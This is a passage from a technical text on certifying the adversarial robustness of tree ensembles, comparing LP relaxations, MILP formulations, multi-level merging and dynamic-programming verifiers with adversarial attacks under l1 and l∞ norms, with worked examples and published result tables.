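Calzavara and colleagues report that their tool was up to 100 times faster than existing verifiers on ordinary boosted ensembles. The method restricts training, because a tree can't use a threshold close to one that an earlier tree uses for the same feature. Ordinary ensembles seldom meet this condition. In the example, trees 1 and 3 both test x2 ≤ 0.3, so the distance between their thresholds is zero and the method doesn't apply to them at any positive budget.

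## Cheaper lower bounds for sums of trees

A certificate for a budget ε may be easy to find even when the exact radius is hard to compute. The methods in this section search every combination of leaves that an input within the budget can reach, plus some that no such input can reach. If the label stays the same across all of them, the methods certify the input. They are therefore sound but incomplete, since they can fail to certify a robust input when only unreachable combinations change the label.

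### Fractions of a flip

The LP relaxation of the MILP lets the test variables take any value between 0 and 1. This only adds solutions, so the minimum is a lower bound on the radius.

Take three stumps on separate features. Each votes −1 at the input, and each flips to +1 when its own feature moves by 0.2. Let u1, u2 and u3 equal 1 for a flipped stump and 0 otherwise. The relaxation is:

```
minimise    0.2·u1 + 0.2·u2 + 0.2·u3
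subject to  −3 + 2·u1 + 2·u2 + 2·u3 ≥ 0
            u1, u2, u3 between 0 and 1
```

When the variables must be whole numbers, one flip leaves the total at −1 and two flips raise it to 1, so the radius is 0.4. The relaxation allows fractions, so the three variables need to sum to only 1.5. This amounts to flipping one and a half stumps, with a total l1 change of 0.3. Multiplying the constraint by 0.1 proves that no solution to the relaxation has a smaller change. The relaxation therefore certifies the label only for changes below 0.3, although the label is safe up to 0.4.

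The loss can be much larger when leaves hold scores instead of votes. If a single stump outputs −1 at the input and 9 after a move of 0.2, the true radius is 0.2. The relaxation allows a tenth of a flip, which brings the total to 0, so its lower bound is 0.02.

Both examples have simple repairs. In the first, three votes of ±1 can't sum to 0, so the constraint can require a total of at least 1, which takes two full flips and gives a bound of 0.4. In the second, the total needs to rise by only 1, so the verifier can replace the score 9 with 0. The whole-number solutions stay the same, but now only a full flip reaches 0, and the bound becomes 0.2. MILP solvers make many such repairs before splitting cases. An LP solver that receives only the relaxed program can't, because that program doesn't specify which variables were originally restricted to whole numbers.

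For stumps, the error is bounded even without repairs. The relaxed program has an optimal solution that is either a real input or a weighted average of two real inputs that differ in one feature. At least one of the two has a changed label (or a total of exactly 0), so the radius exceeds the relaxation's minimum by at most the l1 distance needed to move that one feature. With 101 stumps like the three above, the relaxation's minimum is 10.1 and the radius is 10.2.

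### An average of two inputs

Larger trees have no such guarantee. For the three-tree ensemble of the previous section and the input (0.3, 0.2), the relaxation gives 0.3, while the radius is 0.5. Its solution is the average of two inputs that both have x2 between 0.3 and 0.6:

| Input | Leaves | Total | l1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 up to 0.5 | A, E, H | −3 | 0.1 |
| x1 above 0.7 | D, F, H | 3 | 0.5 |
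| half of each | | 0 | 0.3 |

The first input keeps its label, and the second is the nearest input with a different label. Their average only just satisfies the changed-label constraint, and its objective value is far lower than the second input's.

A few lines of arithmetic prove that the relaxation can't go below 0.3. In the MILP, the changed-label constraint simplifies to b + d ≥ 2·p2 + q1 − 0.5. The tree constraints give b ≤ 1 − q2 and d ≤ 1 − p1, and so:

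```
p1 + 2·p2 + q1 + q2 ≤ 2.5        times 4
p1 − p2 ≤ 0                      times 2
q2 ≤ 1                           times 5
−q1 ≤ 0                          times 1
-----------------------------------------
6·p1 + 6·p2 + 3·q1 + 9·q2 ≤ 15
```

Dividing the last line by 30 shows that the amount the objective subtracts from 0.8 is at most 0.5.

Fixing the budget first helps the relaxation, as it helped the MILP. For budgets below 0.4, tree 2 stays at −3, so a verifier that fixes unreachable tests before solving the relaxation can certify every budget in that range. From 0.4 to 0.5, all the tests are within reach, and the relaxation fails again.

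### What a tight formulation can and can't do

The same MILP can be written in several ways that have the same whole-number solutions but allow different fractional ones. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (Mišić, 2017) compares two of them for finding the input with the highest prediction, such as the most active drug molecule. Mišić's formulation limits the sum of the leaves on each side of a test. At the root of tree 1, it requires a + b ≤ p1. The standard alternative requires a ≤ p1 and b ≤ p1 separately, so when p1 is one half, both leaves can be half active and together count as a full leaf.

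The grouped relaxation is provably at least as tight as the standard one. On random forests of 10 to 500 trees from four data sets, its maximum was 0% to 4.5% above the true maximum, while the standard relaxation's was about 480% to 12,000% above it. Gurobi solved the corresponding MILP within half an hour in only two of 20 cases.

The figures are enormous because the standard alternative also omits the requirement that a tree's leaf variables sum to 1. If every test is set to one half, every leaf can be half active. The largest forest for the wine data had about 326 leaves per tree, so each tree could contribute as much as 163 fully active leaves.

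The small gaps do not imply good certificates, even though Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP already groups its leaves, because a search for the highest prediction has no changed-label constraint. When the problem is to find a radius, the solution with the smallest feature change usually has a total of exactly 0, where averages of inputs on both sides of the decision weaken the lower bound.

Biggs and Perakis (2023), in *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations*, study when a relaxation is ideal, meaning that the variables that should be whole numbers are whole at every corner of the relaxed set. A linear objective with a finite optimum always reaches that optimum at a corner, so the LP then solves the MILP exactly. Even for one tree, Mišić's formulation can have fractional corners, for example when a path tests w ≤ 5 and then w ≤ 2. Biggs and Perakis propose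 a formulation with one variable per leaf and prove it ideal for any single tree. It keeps each feature between the weighted average of the leaves' lower bounds on that feature and the weighted average of their upper bounds.

The single-tree proof does not apply to a sum of trees. In the paper's example, a feature w runs from 0 to 3. The first tree outputs 1 up to w = 1 and 4 above it, and the second outputs 2 up to w = 2 and 3 above it. At w = 1, the relaxation can put the first tree in its upper leaf and split the second evenly between its leaves, so their outputs average 3.25. Real inputs just above w = 1 give an average of 3, and no mixture of inputs with mean w = 1 gives more. The relaxation is exact for each tree alone, but it does not require both trees to use the same mixture of inputs.

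Adding one linear constraint to the ideal formulation of a single tree can also create fractional corners, as Biggs and Perakis show with w1 + w2 ≤ 3. An l1 budget is such a constraint. An l∞ budget restricts each feature separately, so it fixes some of the test variables without linking features. For an ensemble of stumps, the relaxation therefore finds the worst score exactly under a fixed l∞ budget, but becomes a fractional knapsack problem under an l1 budget.

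The bound also depends on how the program measures distance. Suppose a tree with one feature gives the input's label between 0.2 and 0.8 and the other label outside that range, and the input is 0.5. The radius is 0.3. If the program allows only the two outer leaves but measures the distance from the input to the averaged feature value, it can give each leaf a weight of one half and average the values 0.2 and 0.8 to get 0.5, at a distance of 0. If it instead averages the leaves' own distances, the same weights give half of 0.3 plus half of 0.3, which is the correct radius. Ideal formulations are exact for linear objectives, but the distance to a fixed point isn't linear in the feature value.

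Biggs and Perakis also tighten the grouped formulation with constraints that combine tests of the same feature in different branches. In tree 1, an input with x2 above 0.6 cannot be in A or C, so a + c ≤ q2. Likewise, an input with x2 at most 0.3 cannot be in B or D, so b + d ≤ 1 − q1. Such constraints make the relaxation ideal for any number of trees that share a single feature. In simulations, the improvement was large with few features but shrank as features were added. The denser constraints also made the full MILP slower.

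Adding both constraints to the three-tree program leaves its minimum at 0.3. No better description of the trees could raise it, because the solution is an average of two real inputs, and any valid relaxation must allow such averages. Raising the minimum above 0.3 requires using the changed-label constraint itself, as in the repairs above, or splitting into cases.

### The relaxation in practice, under l∞

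Chen and colleagues measured how loose the relaxation is under the l∞ norm. They made every yes-or-no variable in the MILP continuous and compared the resulting minimum with the exact radius on boosted trees for nine data sets. The table shows the six data sets with two classes, for models with ordinary training, and includes the multi-level method described below.

| Data set | Trees | Exact l∞ radius | LP relaxation | Multi-level | MILP time | LP time | Multi-level time |
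|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.210 | 0.064 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.009 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.026 s | 0.018 s |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 4.6 s | 2.7 s | 0.10 s |
| Webspam | 100 | 0.00076 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 40 s | 0.40 s |
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.0028 | 0.00035 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 50 min | 1.3 s |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.016 | 0.046 | 23 s | 12 s | 0.59 s |

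(These are averages over 500 inputs, except that the slow MILP and LP runs on HIGGS used 50.)

Over all nine data sets, with ordinary and robust training, the relaxation certified between 4% and 31% of the average exact radius and took between 38% and 92% of the MILP's time. With that much time, it would be better to run the MILP solver and stop it early, since its lower bound starts at the relaxation's value and only rises.

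These percentages don't apply to l1. For the 101 stumps, the l∞ radius is 0.2 because all the features can move at once. The relaxation flips every stump halfway and gives 0.1, half the true value, while under l1 it was off by 1%. The l∞ relaxation might also have been more accurate if the researchers had fixed a budget and removed the unreachable tests first. Doing so makes it exact in this example.

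### Merging trees in groups

The multi-level method of Chen and colleagues works with whole leaves instead of fractions. For an input where the ensemble's total is negative and a fixed budget ε, the method proceeds as follows.

1. In each tree, discard every leaf whose box is more than ε from the input.
2. Divide the trees into small groups, typically of two to four.
3. In each group, list every choice of one leaf per tree whose boxes overlap. Store the common box and the sum of the leaf values.
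4. Treat each group as a single new tree, with the listed combinations as its leaves, and repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as time allows.
5. Take the highest value in each group and add these values up. If the sum is still negative, the input has its certificate.

Step 5 is sound because any input within the budget matches one listed combination in each group, and that combination's value is at most the group's highest. The bound may be too pessimistic, since the highest values of different groups may require incompatible inputs. Each round of merging removes some of these conflicts, and the answer is exact once only one group is left. The user can stop after any round and still have a valid bound. To estimate a radius, Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure for ten budgets, halving the range each time.

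Listing the combinations two trees at a time saves work, because an empty overlap rules out every larger combination that contains it. Even the complete list is manageable when there are few features. For K trees with n leaves each and d features, it has at most on the order of (2Kn)^d entries, which is polynomial in K and n for fixed d.

For an l1 budget, Wang and colleagues add their distance check from the previous section to step 3. The verifier applies the gap formula to each common box and drops the combination if the distance exceeds ε.

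In the three-tree ensemble, for example, all eight leaves are within reach at ε = 0.45. The highest values of the three trees add up to 3, so there is no certificate yet. Merging trees 1 and 2 gives six combinations.

| Leaves | Sum | l1 distance | l∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, E | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| B, E | −2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C, E | −4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D, E | −2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C, F | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
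| D, F | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The l1 check removes the combination of D and F. The highest remaining sum is 0, and tree 3 can add at most 1, so the bound is 1 and the input is still not certified. In the next round, C and F can combine only with G, because C and H require contradictory values of x2. Their total is −1, and no other combination has a higher total, so the input is certified. Without the l1 check, the combination of D, F and H would have stayed on the list with a total of 3, and even the last round would not have certified the input.

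The bound also depends on how the trees are grouped. Merging trees 1 and 3 first gives a combined value of 2, and tree 2 can add 1, so the bound after that round is still 3.

Under l∞, the method worked well on large models in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Its bounds were 66% to 100% of the exact radius, and on HIGGS it was about 3,000 times as fast as the MILP. They also tried a stricter version of step 5 that also requires the combinations chosen in neighbouring groups to overlap. On HIGGS, this raised the bound only from 0.0022 to 0.0023, but increased the time from 1.3 to 22 seconds.

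Step 5 has another weakness under l1, because it lets every group use the whole budget. Suppose there are 20 stumps on separate features, each voting −1 and flipping its vote when its feature changes by 0.2. Changing the label requires ten flips, so the radius is 2. Two rounds with groups of three produce groups of 9, 9 and 2 stumps. At a budget of 0.8, each large group can flip four stumps and the small one can flip both, which makes ten flips, so the method certifies only budgets below 0.8. With 200 such stumps, the radius is 20, but the method certifies only budgets below 1.

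The LP relaxation gives the exact radius in both cases because it makes all the stumps share one budget. This example is extreme, since trees in real ensembles have many features in common, which reduces the waste. Still, it shows that the multi-level method may not beat the relaxation under l1 as it does under l∞. A verifier can run both and keep the larger bound.

### One table for all the stumps

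For stumps, Wang and colleagues divide the budget among features by dynamic programming, with a table like the one in the previous section's knapsack method. Each entry holds the worst total score for a given budget. They fill in the table feature by feature instead of tree by tree because several stumps may test the same feature. To add a feature, the program tries every way of dividing the budget between it and the earlier ones.

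Distances are rarely whole numbers, so the program has to round them to a grid, and rounding them up can make the verifier unsound. Suppose an ensemble has a total of 8.5 and three stumps on separate features:

| Stump | Distance to its threshold | Drop in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 7 |

Flipping stumps 1 and 2 makes the total −0.5, so the radius is 0.29. With a step of 0.1, rounding the distances up turns 0.12 and 0.17 into 0.2 each. Flipping both then seems to require a total change of 0.4, and the verifier would wrongly certify a budget of 0.3.

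Wang and colleagues prevent this by correcting their recursion. When a feature uses b of the a steps, the earlier features get a − b + 1 steps instead of a − b. The extra step makes up for the part of the last step that the feature may not have needed. Over the whole table, this has the same effect as rounding every distance down.

At a budget of 0.25, which allows two full steps, the table for the example is:

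| Steps spent | Start | After stump 1 | After stump 2 | After stump 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last entry is negative, so the verifier doesn't certify 0.25, although the radius is 0.29. With a step of 0.02, the distances become 6, 8 and 13 steps, and the budget becomes 12. Stumps 1 and 2 together now require 14 steps, which exceeds the budget, so the verifier certifies 0.25.

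Rounding down understates the change in each moved feature by less than one step, so if the stumps use m features, the verifier certifies every budget at least m steps below the radius. Features that no stump uses don't add to this gap.

The same table doesn't work for ordinary trees, because it would count a move once for every tree that needs it. In the three-tree ensemble, it would put D, F and H at 0.8 instead of 0.5 and wrongly certify a budget of 0.6. Large-spread ensembles avoid this double counting.

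### Results under l1

Wang and colleagues tested both methods against the MILP under l1. For stumps, they used the table method on ensembles of 20.

| Data set | l1 budget | Verified error, MILP | Verified error, table | MILP time | Table time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 10.94% | 10.94% | 0.030 s | 0.00025 s | 120× |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 35.06% | 35.06% | 0.017 s | 0.0004 s | 40× |
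| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.1 | 10.45% | 10.55% | 0.105 s | 0.0013 s | 81× |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 3.30% | 3.35% | 0.11 s | 0.0013 s | 71× |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 9.64% | 9.69% | 0.099 s | 0.0012 s | 82× |

(The printed table labels the budgets as l∞, but four of the five rows match l1 results elsewhere in the paper.)

The results on the image data differ by one or two pictures out of about 2,000. The grid steps were between 0.0002 and 0.01, small enough that rounding had very little effect.

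For ensembles of 20 trees, they used the multi-level method with groups of three and two rounds of merging.

| Data set | l1 budget | Verified error, MILP | Verified error, multi-level | MILP time | Multi-level time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 8.03% | 8.03% | 0.036 s | 0.012 s | 3× |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 33.12% | 33.12% | 0.027 s | 0.012 s | 2.3× |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 0.091 s | 0.011 s | 8.2× |
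| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 4.20% | 4.20% | 0.088 s | 0.011 s | 8× |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 8.60% | 8.80% | 0.098 s | 0.012 s | 8.2× |

The modest speed-ups probably have more to do with the size of the models than with the method. The MILP never took more than about a tenth of a second, so there was little time to save. The multi-level method took almost the same time on every data set, which suggests a fixed overhead.

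The close agreement in verified error is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two rounds of merging put up to nine trees in a group, so 20 trees form only three groups, which makes the method close to an exact search. An ensemble of 200 trees would form 23 groups, and the bound would let each one use the whole l1 budget. The researchers had also trained all these models to resist l∞ changes. They compared the methods at only one budget per data set, and two verifiers can give the same verified error at a budget of 0.3 but very different radii for the same inputs.

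The same paper's training experiments include ensembles of up to 40 stumps, but those were verified with the MILP. The l1 results therefore cover far smaller models than the l∞ tests of Chen and colleagues, which went up to 1,000 trees. The difference in size matters less for stumps, because the table's error bound depends on the grid step and the number of features in use, and a finer grid can keep it small in a larger ensemble. The multi-level method has no comparable guarantee until the last round of merging.

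## How certified radii compare with what attacks find

A certified radius is a lower bound on the smallest l1 change that alters the tree's prediction, but the certificate alone doesn't show how loose that bound is. A successful attack gives an upper bound to compare it with. If the two bounds are close, both are tight. Otherwise at least one is loose, and it usually takes an exact method to tell which.

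### Four error rates in a fixed order

For one test set, one norm and one budget, four error rates must come in this order:

clean error ≤ error under attack ≤ robust test error ≤ verified error

The clean error counts the unmodified inputs that the model misclassifies. The error under attack also counts the inputs whose predicted label a particular attack changed within the budget. The robust test error and the verified error have the same meaning as before.

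In the first section's example, a tree misclassified 50 of 1,000 test inputs, an attack changed the label of 60 more, and a verifier certified 850, which left 40 undecided. Suppose an exact method now finds that 10 of those 40 are vulnerable. The four rates are then 5% (ordinary error), 11% (error under the attack), 12% (exact robust error) and 15% (the verifier's upper bound). The step from 5% to 11% is a demonstrated weakness of the model, because anyone can run the 60 altered inputs and see the labels change. The step from 11% to 12% comes from vulnerable inputs the attack missed, and the step from 12% to 15% comes from robust inputs the verifier could not certify. Without the exact method, an evaluator would know only that these last two steps total 4 percentage points.

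If measured rates come in a different order, the evaluation contains a mistake. The attack and the verifier may have run on different inputs or used different norms. A contradiction on a single input is more informative. If an attack appears to change an input's label with a move smaller than the certified budget, running the model on the altered input and adding up the absolute feature changes can confirm it. If the label does change and the total is below the budget, the certificate is false. An attack is therefore also an easy way to test a verifier's code. It could expose, for instance, a verifier that counts repeated tests of one feature twice.

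### What a weak search misses on a single tree

For a single tree, the exact search over leaves is an optimal attack, and Yang and colleagues point out that an optimal attack also certifies the radius. The last three error rates are therefore equal when an evaluator uses this search. If another attack gives a lower error rate, the whole difference comes from adversarial examples that attack failed to find.

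In the example tree from the first section, suppose an attack starts from the input (0.3, 0.2) and changes one feature at a time. Raising x1 leads only to leaf C, which has the original label. Raising x2 just above 0.6 leads to leaf B and changes the label, at an l1 distance of about 0.4. Leaf D is only about 0.3 away, but reaching it requires raising both features, and raising either one by that amount alone doesn't change the label. The attack therefore returns 0.4. An evaluator who relied on it would call the input safe within an l1 distance of 0.35, although moving to (0.51, 0.31), a distance of 0.32, changes the label.

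Deeper trees make this worse, because reaching a leaf at depth 8 may require changing up to eight features together. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, measured how far a one-feature search falls short of the exact minimum on boosted trees. Their search starts from an altered input that already has a different label and moves it back towards the original, one feature at a time. (Starting in leaf B of the example tree, it would also stop at 0.4.) On ten-class MNIST digits, the search ended at an average l2 distance of 0.229, while the exact minimum averaged 0.043. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the averages were 0.181 and 0.049. They did not measure this search under l1.

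### How attacks work without slopes

Since flat leaves offer no slope to follow, attacks on trees need something else to guide them.

Kantchelian and colleagues designed a fast version of coordinate search for tree ensembles. Each step changes whichever single feature moves the total score furthest towards the other class, and the search stops when the label flips. Their program walks through each tree once, because running the model on every possible change would take too long. It abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing two features. For each leaf it can reach, it records which feature must change, the interval the new value must fall in, and how much the score would change. It then sorts these records across all trees to find the best single change.

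This search tries to change few features, so it suits l0 but can do badly under l1. In the three-tree ensemble, the input (0.3, 0.2) has a total of −5. Raising either x1 above 0.7 or x2 above 0.6 lifts the total to −1, so the search may pick either. If it picks x2, it next raises x1 above 0.7, and the total becomes 3. The attack changes two features, which is the minimum, but its l1 size is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, while the radius is 0.5. Lowering x2 to just above 0.3 keeps the input in the same leaf of every tree and reduces the l1 size to 0.5. Anyone measuring such an attack in l1 should at least make this correction, which takes one application of the gap formula.

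In 2016, Papernot and colleagues proposed a leaf-search heuristic that starts at the leaf the input reaches and looks nearby in the tree for a leaf with a different label. A leaf that is close in the tree may not be close in feature space. In the example tree, leaf A's sibling B is at distance 0.4, but leaf D, on the other side of the root, is closer.

**Region search**, a shortcut from Yang and colleagues, checks only the regions around nearby training points with another label, 100 of them in their tests on random forests. If the example tree's only class 1 training points lie in leaf B, the search never checks D.

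**Label-only attacks** use only the label that the model returns. Given the original input and any input with a different label, a program can locate a border by repeatedly halving the line between them. OPT, by Cheng and colleagues, treats the distance to the border as a function of direction and searches for the direction in which it is smallest. Sign-OPT is a later version that needs fewer queries. HopSkipJump instead stays near the border. It tests random points around its current position, uses their labels to estimate which way the border faces, takes a step and repeats the halving.

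The distance to the border varies with direction even where the model's output is constant, so these attacks can use it to guide their search. They may still end up at a border point that isn't the nearest one. The table gives the l1 distance from (0.3, 0.2) to the first label change in the example tree when both features increase in fixed proportion.

| Share of the change in x1 | Other-label leaf reached | l1 distance |
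|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0.40 |
| 1/6 | B | 0.48 |
| 1/3 | D | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | D | 0.40 |
| 2/3 | D | 0.30 |
| 5/6 | D | 0.60 |

A search that starts with a share below one third and accepts only small improvements will move to a share of 0 and stop at a distance of 0.4. It would have to get past a distance of 0.6 to reach the direction that gives 0.3. With two features, a few random starts solve this. With 784, there are far more directions than any attack can try, and each step takes many model queries. In the tests of Zhang and colleagues, Sign-OPT used 200 queries per step and HopSkipJump used between 100 and 632.

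**Search over neighbouring leaf combinations.** Zhang and colleagues' own attack uses the structure of the trees. It works as follows.

1. Draw a random input with another label and move it as far towards the original as it can go while keeping that label.
2. Note the leaf it reaches in each tree, and find the point of their common box that is nearest to the original.
3. Select the trees whose leaf boxes have an edge at that point. Only a new leaf in one of these trees can allow a closer point.
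4. For each selected tree, list the other leaves that overlap the common box of all the remaining trees.
5. Among the resulting combinations with another label, move to the closest one. Repeat from step 3 until none is closer.

Changing one leaf can move several features at once, which the one-feature search cannot do. Evaluating each candidate also takes little compute, because only one tree's contribution to the total changes. On an MNIST model with 400 relevant trees, the attack evaluated about 368 combinations per step and stopped after about 159 steps. Zhang and colleagues estimated that each step takes roughly as much work as running the model once.

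The attack can still get stuck when a better answer requires changing two trees together. Take the three stumps from the knapsack example, with distances 3, 4 and 5, drops of 4, 5 and 7, and a starting total of 8.5. The smallest change that flips the label has distance 7 and flips stumps 1 and 2. If the attack starts with stumps 1 and 3 flipped, at distance 8, it stops there, because undoing either flip restores the original label and flipping stump 2 only adds distance. If it starts with all three flipped, it undoes stump 3 first, because that reduces the distance most, and reaches 7. The actual attack therefore uses 20 random starts, and when it gets stuck, it also tries random changes to its best answer.

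### Single trees, measured under l∞

Yang and colleagues compared two of these attacks with the exact search on single trees of depth at most 5. They used 100 correctly classified inputs per data set and scaled all features to between 0 and 1. They measured all distances in l∞, so the ratios between them don't support definite conclusions about l1.

| Data set | Exact | Leaf search | Label-only (OPT) |
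|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.070 | 0.140 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.255 | 0.459 | 0.334 |
| Forest cover | 0.051 | 0.254 | 0.083 |
| Diabetes | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.133 |
| Fashion-MNIST 0 vs. 6 | 0.079 | 0.189 | 0.134 |
| Fashion-MNIST 3 vs. 5 | 0.115 | 0.262 | 0.185 |
| Fourclass | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.197 |
| Half-moons | 0.085 | 0.098 | 0.148 |
| MNIST 1 vs. 7 | 0.123 | 0.219 | 0.171 |

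The leaf search overestimated the average radius by a factor of 1.2 to 5, and the label-only attack overestimated it by a factor of 1.3 to 2. The label-only attack did better on eight of the nine data sets, even though the leaf search had access to the tree, so access to the model is of little use without a good search method.

On a different classifier, which copies the label of the nearest training point, the approximate region search found l∞ distances within 5% of the exact ones. Every region of that classifier contains a training point, so searching near training points is a sensible shortcut, but a forest has far more regions than training points. On random forests, the region search beat the label-only attack on five of the nine data sets. Yang and colleagues could not compute the exact radii there, so these results don't show how close either attack came to them.

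### Ensembles under l1

Zhang and colleagues compared attacks, certificates and exact radii under l1 on the same boosted trees. They used ordinary training, features between 0 and 1, and, for each data set, the first 50 test inputs or a similar sample of 50.

| Data set | Trees | Certificate | Exact radius | Neighbouring leaves | Cube | Sign-OPT | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
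| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.367 | 0.372 | 0.372 | 1.02 | 0.413 | 0.535 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.095 | 0.126 | 0.131 | 0.290 | 0.183 | 0.294 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 0.044 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.247 | 0.075 | 0.286 |
| Webspam | 100 | 0.0003 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.287 | 0.614 |
| Forest cover | 160 | 0.024 | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.132 | 0.074 | 0.223 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.611 |
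| MNIST | 400 | 0.013 | 0.207 | 0.341 | 2.16 | 22.8 | 46.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 400 | 0.013 | 0.181 | 0.260 | 1.20 | 13.8 | 42.7 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.568 | 0.783 | 3.73 | 35.4 | 25.9 |

(For data with more than two classes, the number of trees covers the two classes that compete for the label. Cube, an attack by Andriushchenko and Hein, makes random changes to a few features at a time and keeps those that move the score in the right direction. It minimises the l∞ distance, and the table gives the l1 size of what it found.)

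The search over neighbouring leaves found average radii between 1.00 and 1.65 times the exact ones on every data set. Sign-OPT was within a factor of 1.5 on four data sets with few features, but on MNIST its average radius was 110 times the exact one. The region search overestimated the radius by a factor of more than 200 on both ten-class image sets.

The image results are so bad because the l1 norm adds up every small change. An average of 35.4 over 784 pixels is only 0.045 per pixel, which would look small under l∞. The smallest l1 changes usually concentrate on a few pixels, but an attack that moves along a general direction changes nearly every pixel. The region search has a similar problem because hundreds of trees cut the space so finely that the region around a training image hardly extends beyond the image itself. The nearest point in that region is therefore almost as far away as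 another person's handwritten digit.

On the larger models, certificates from the multi-level method with the l1 distance check were much further from the exact radii than the best attack's results were. The average certified radius was 99% of the exact average for breast cancer and about 75% for diabetes and ijcnn1, but only 10% for MNIST 2 vs. 6 and 6% for ten-class MNIST. The close agreement that Wang and colleagues found on ensembles of 20 trees does not extend to these models. A likely cause is that the final sum lets each group of trees use the whole l1 budget.

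A comparison with l∞ supports this explanation. Any l∞ certificate is also an l1 certificate at the same budget. The l∞ version of the method certified an average radius of 0.053 on MNIST 2 vs. 6 and 0.011 on ten-class MNIST, and the l1 version's averages were only 0.057 and 0.013. The comparison is rough because the l∞ averages cover 500 inputs and the l1 averages cover 50. The l∞ certificates reached about 80% of the exact l∞ radius on both datasets, so most of the loss is specific to l1.

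The exact method, a MILP, found l1 radii faster than l∞ radii on all nine models. It took 2.5 seconds instead of 29 for MNIST 2 vs. 6, and 25 minutes instead of 52 for HIGGS. On MNIST 2 vs. 6, the certificate took 1.2 seconds, so waiting about one more second for the exact answer would have given a radius ten times as large. The choice is much harder on HIGGS, where the certificate took 7 seconds and the exact radius took 25 minutes.

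For random forests, Zhang and colleagues published only l2 and l∞ distances. On these forests, the neighbouring-leaf attack's average distance was within 7% of the exact average under l2 and within 17% under l∞. The researchers also tested HopSkipJump only in these two norms, and its average l2 distance on boosted trees for Fashion-MNIST was about 12 times the exact one.

### When a weak attack reverses a comparison

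An attack that overestimates every radius can still be used to decide which of two models is more robust, but only if it overestimates both by a similar factor. Zhang and colleagues repeated the l1 experiment on a second model for MNIST 2 vs. 6, which had been trained against l∞ changes.

| Method | Ordinary model | Robustly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 0.057 | 0.381 |
| Exact radius | 0.568 | 1.78 |
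| Neighbouring leaves | 0.783 | 2.76 |
| Cube | 3.73 | 6.69 |
| Region search | 25.9 | 17.8 |
| Sign-OPT | 35.4 | 23.8 |

The robustly trained model's exact average radius is three times as large as the other model's. However, the region search and Sign-OPT attacks make it appear about a third less robust than the other model, so an evaluator using only these two attacks would have concluded that the training reduced robustness.

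In Chen and colleagues' l∞ experiments on webspam data, the OPT attack correctly showed that robust training helped but greatly understated how much. OPT put the average distance to an adversarial example at 0.027 for an ordinary model and 0.048 for a robustly trained one, an improvement by a factor of 1.8. The exact averages were 0.00076 and 0.015, a factor of about 20. OPT understated the improvement because it overestimated the distance much more for the ordinary model than for the robust one.

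Comparing certificates can mislead in the same way. In the table, the average certified radius rises almost sevenfold and the average exact radius threefold, so part of the apparent gain comes from the model becoming easier to certify. Each model's certified average is still a valid guarantee, but the ratio of the two averages does not measure how much robustness improved.

### What each is good for

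Attacks are fast. On HIGGS, the neighbouring-leaf attack took 0.05 seconds per input under l1, about 1/30,000 of the time the MILP took. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* reports that one exact answer can take up to an hour, depending on model size. Label-only attacks also work on any classifier, including one that an outside auditor can query but not inspect. A successful attack also produces an altered input, which an engineer can examine to see which feature changes changed the prediction.

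Attacks can also handle rules that a linear program can't express. A spam researcher can build a complete tweet, compute its features with the production code and submit it to the detector. The attack discards any candidate tweet that breaks a rule, whatever form the rule takes. To certify the same system, someone would have to find linear constraints that every valid tweet satisfies.

But a failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because the search may have been poor. In the l1 results, someone who tested the MNIST 2 vs. 6 model with Sign-OPT alone would have had little reason to suspect that changes of about 0.57 are enough, on average, to alter its predictions. A better attack could later overturn a favourable result, whereas a correct certificate holds against every possible attack within its budget. The certificate is therefore stronger evidence that a model is safe, even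 when its budget is small.

As with linked features, a certificate may ignore the rules about valid inputs, but an attack has to obey them all. Such a pair brackets both radii:

certificate ≤ radius over all inputs ≤ radius over valid inputs ≤ size of a valid attack

For a stated budget, an evaluator can run the methods from fastest to slowest. The attack runs first and removes the inputs whose label it changes. The fast verifier then runs on the rest, and only the inputs it leaves undecided go to the MILP. In the example with 1,000 test inputs, 40 were undecided. At 25 minutes per input, as on HIGGS, the MILP would take about 17 hours on those 40, compared with more than two weeks on all 950 correctly classified inputs. The undecided inputs may well take longer than average, but fixing the budget also shortens the search.

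The attack can also help the solver directly. Kantchelian and colleagues started Gurobi from the result of their coordinate search. The solver can then drop every case whose lower bound is at least the size of the change that the attack found. In the three-tree ensemble, if the attack finds a change of size 0.5, the solver only has to prove that no smaller change alters the label. If time runs out first, the radius lies between the solver's lower bound and the size of the smallest change found so far that alters the label.

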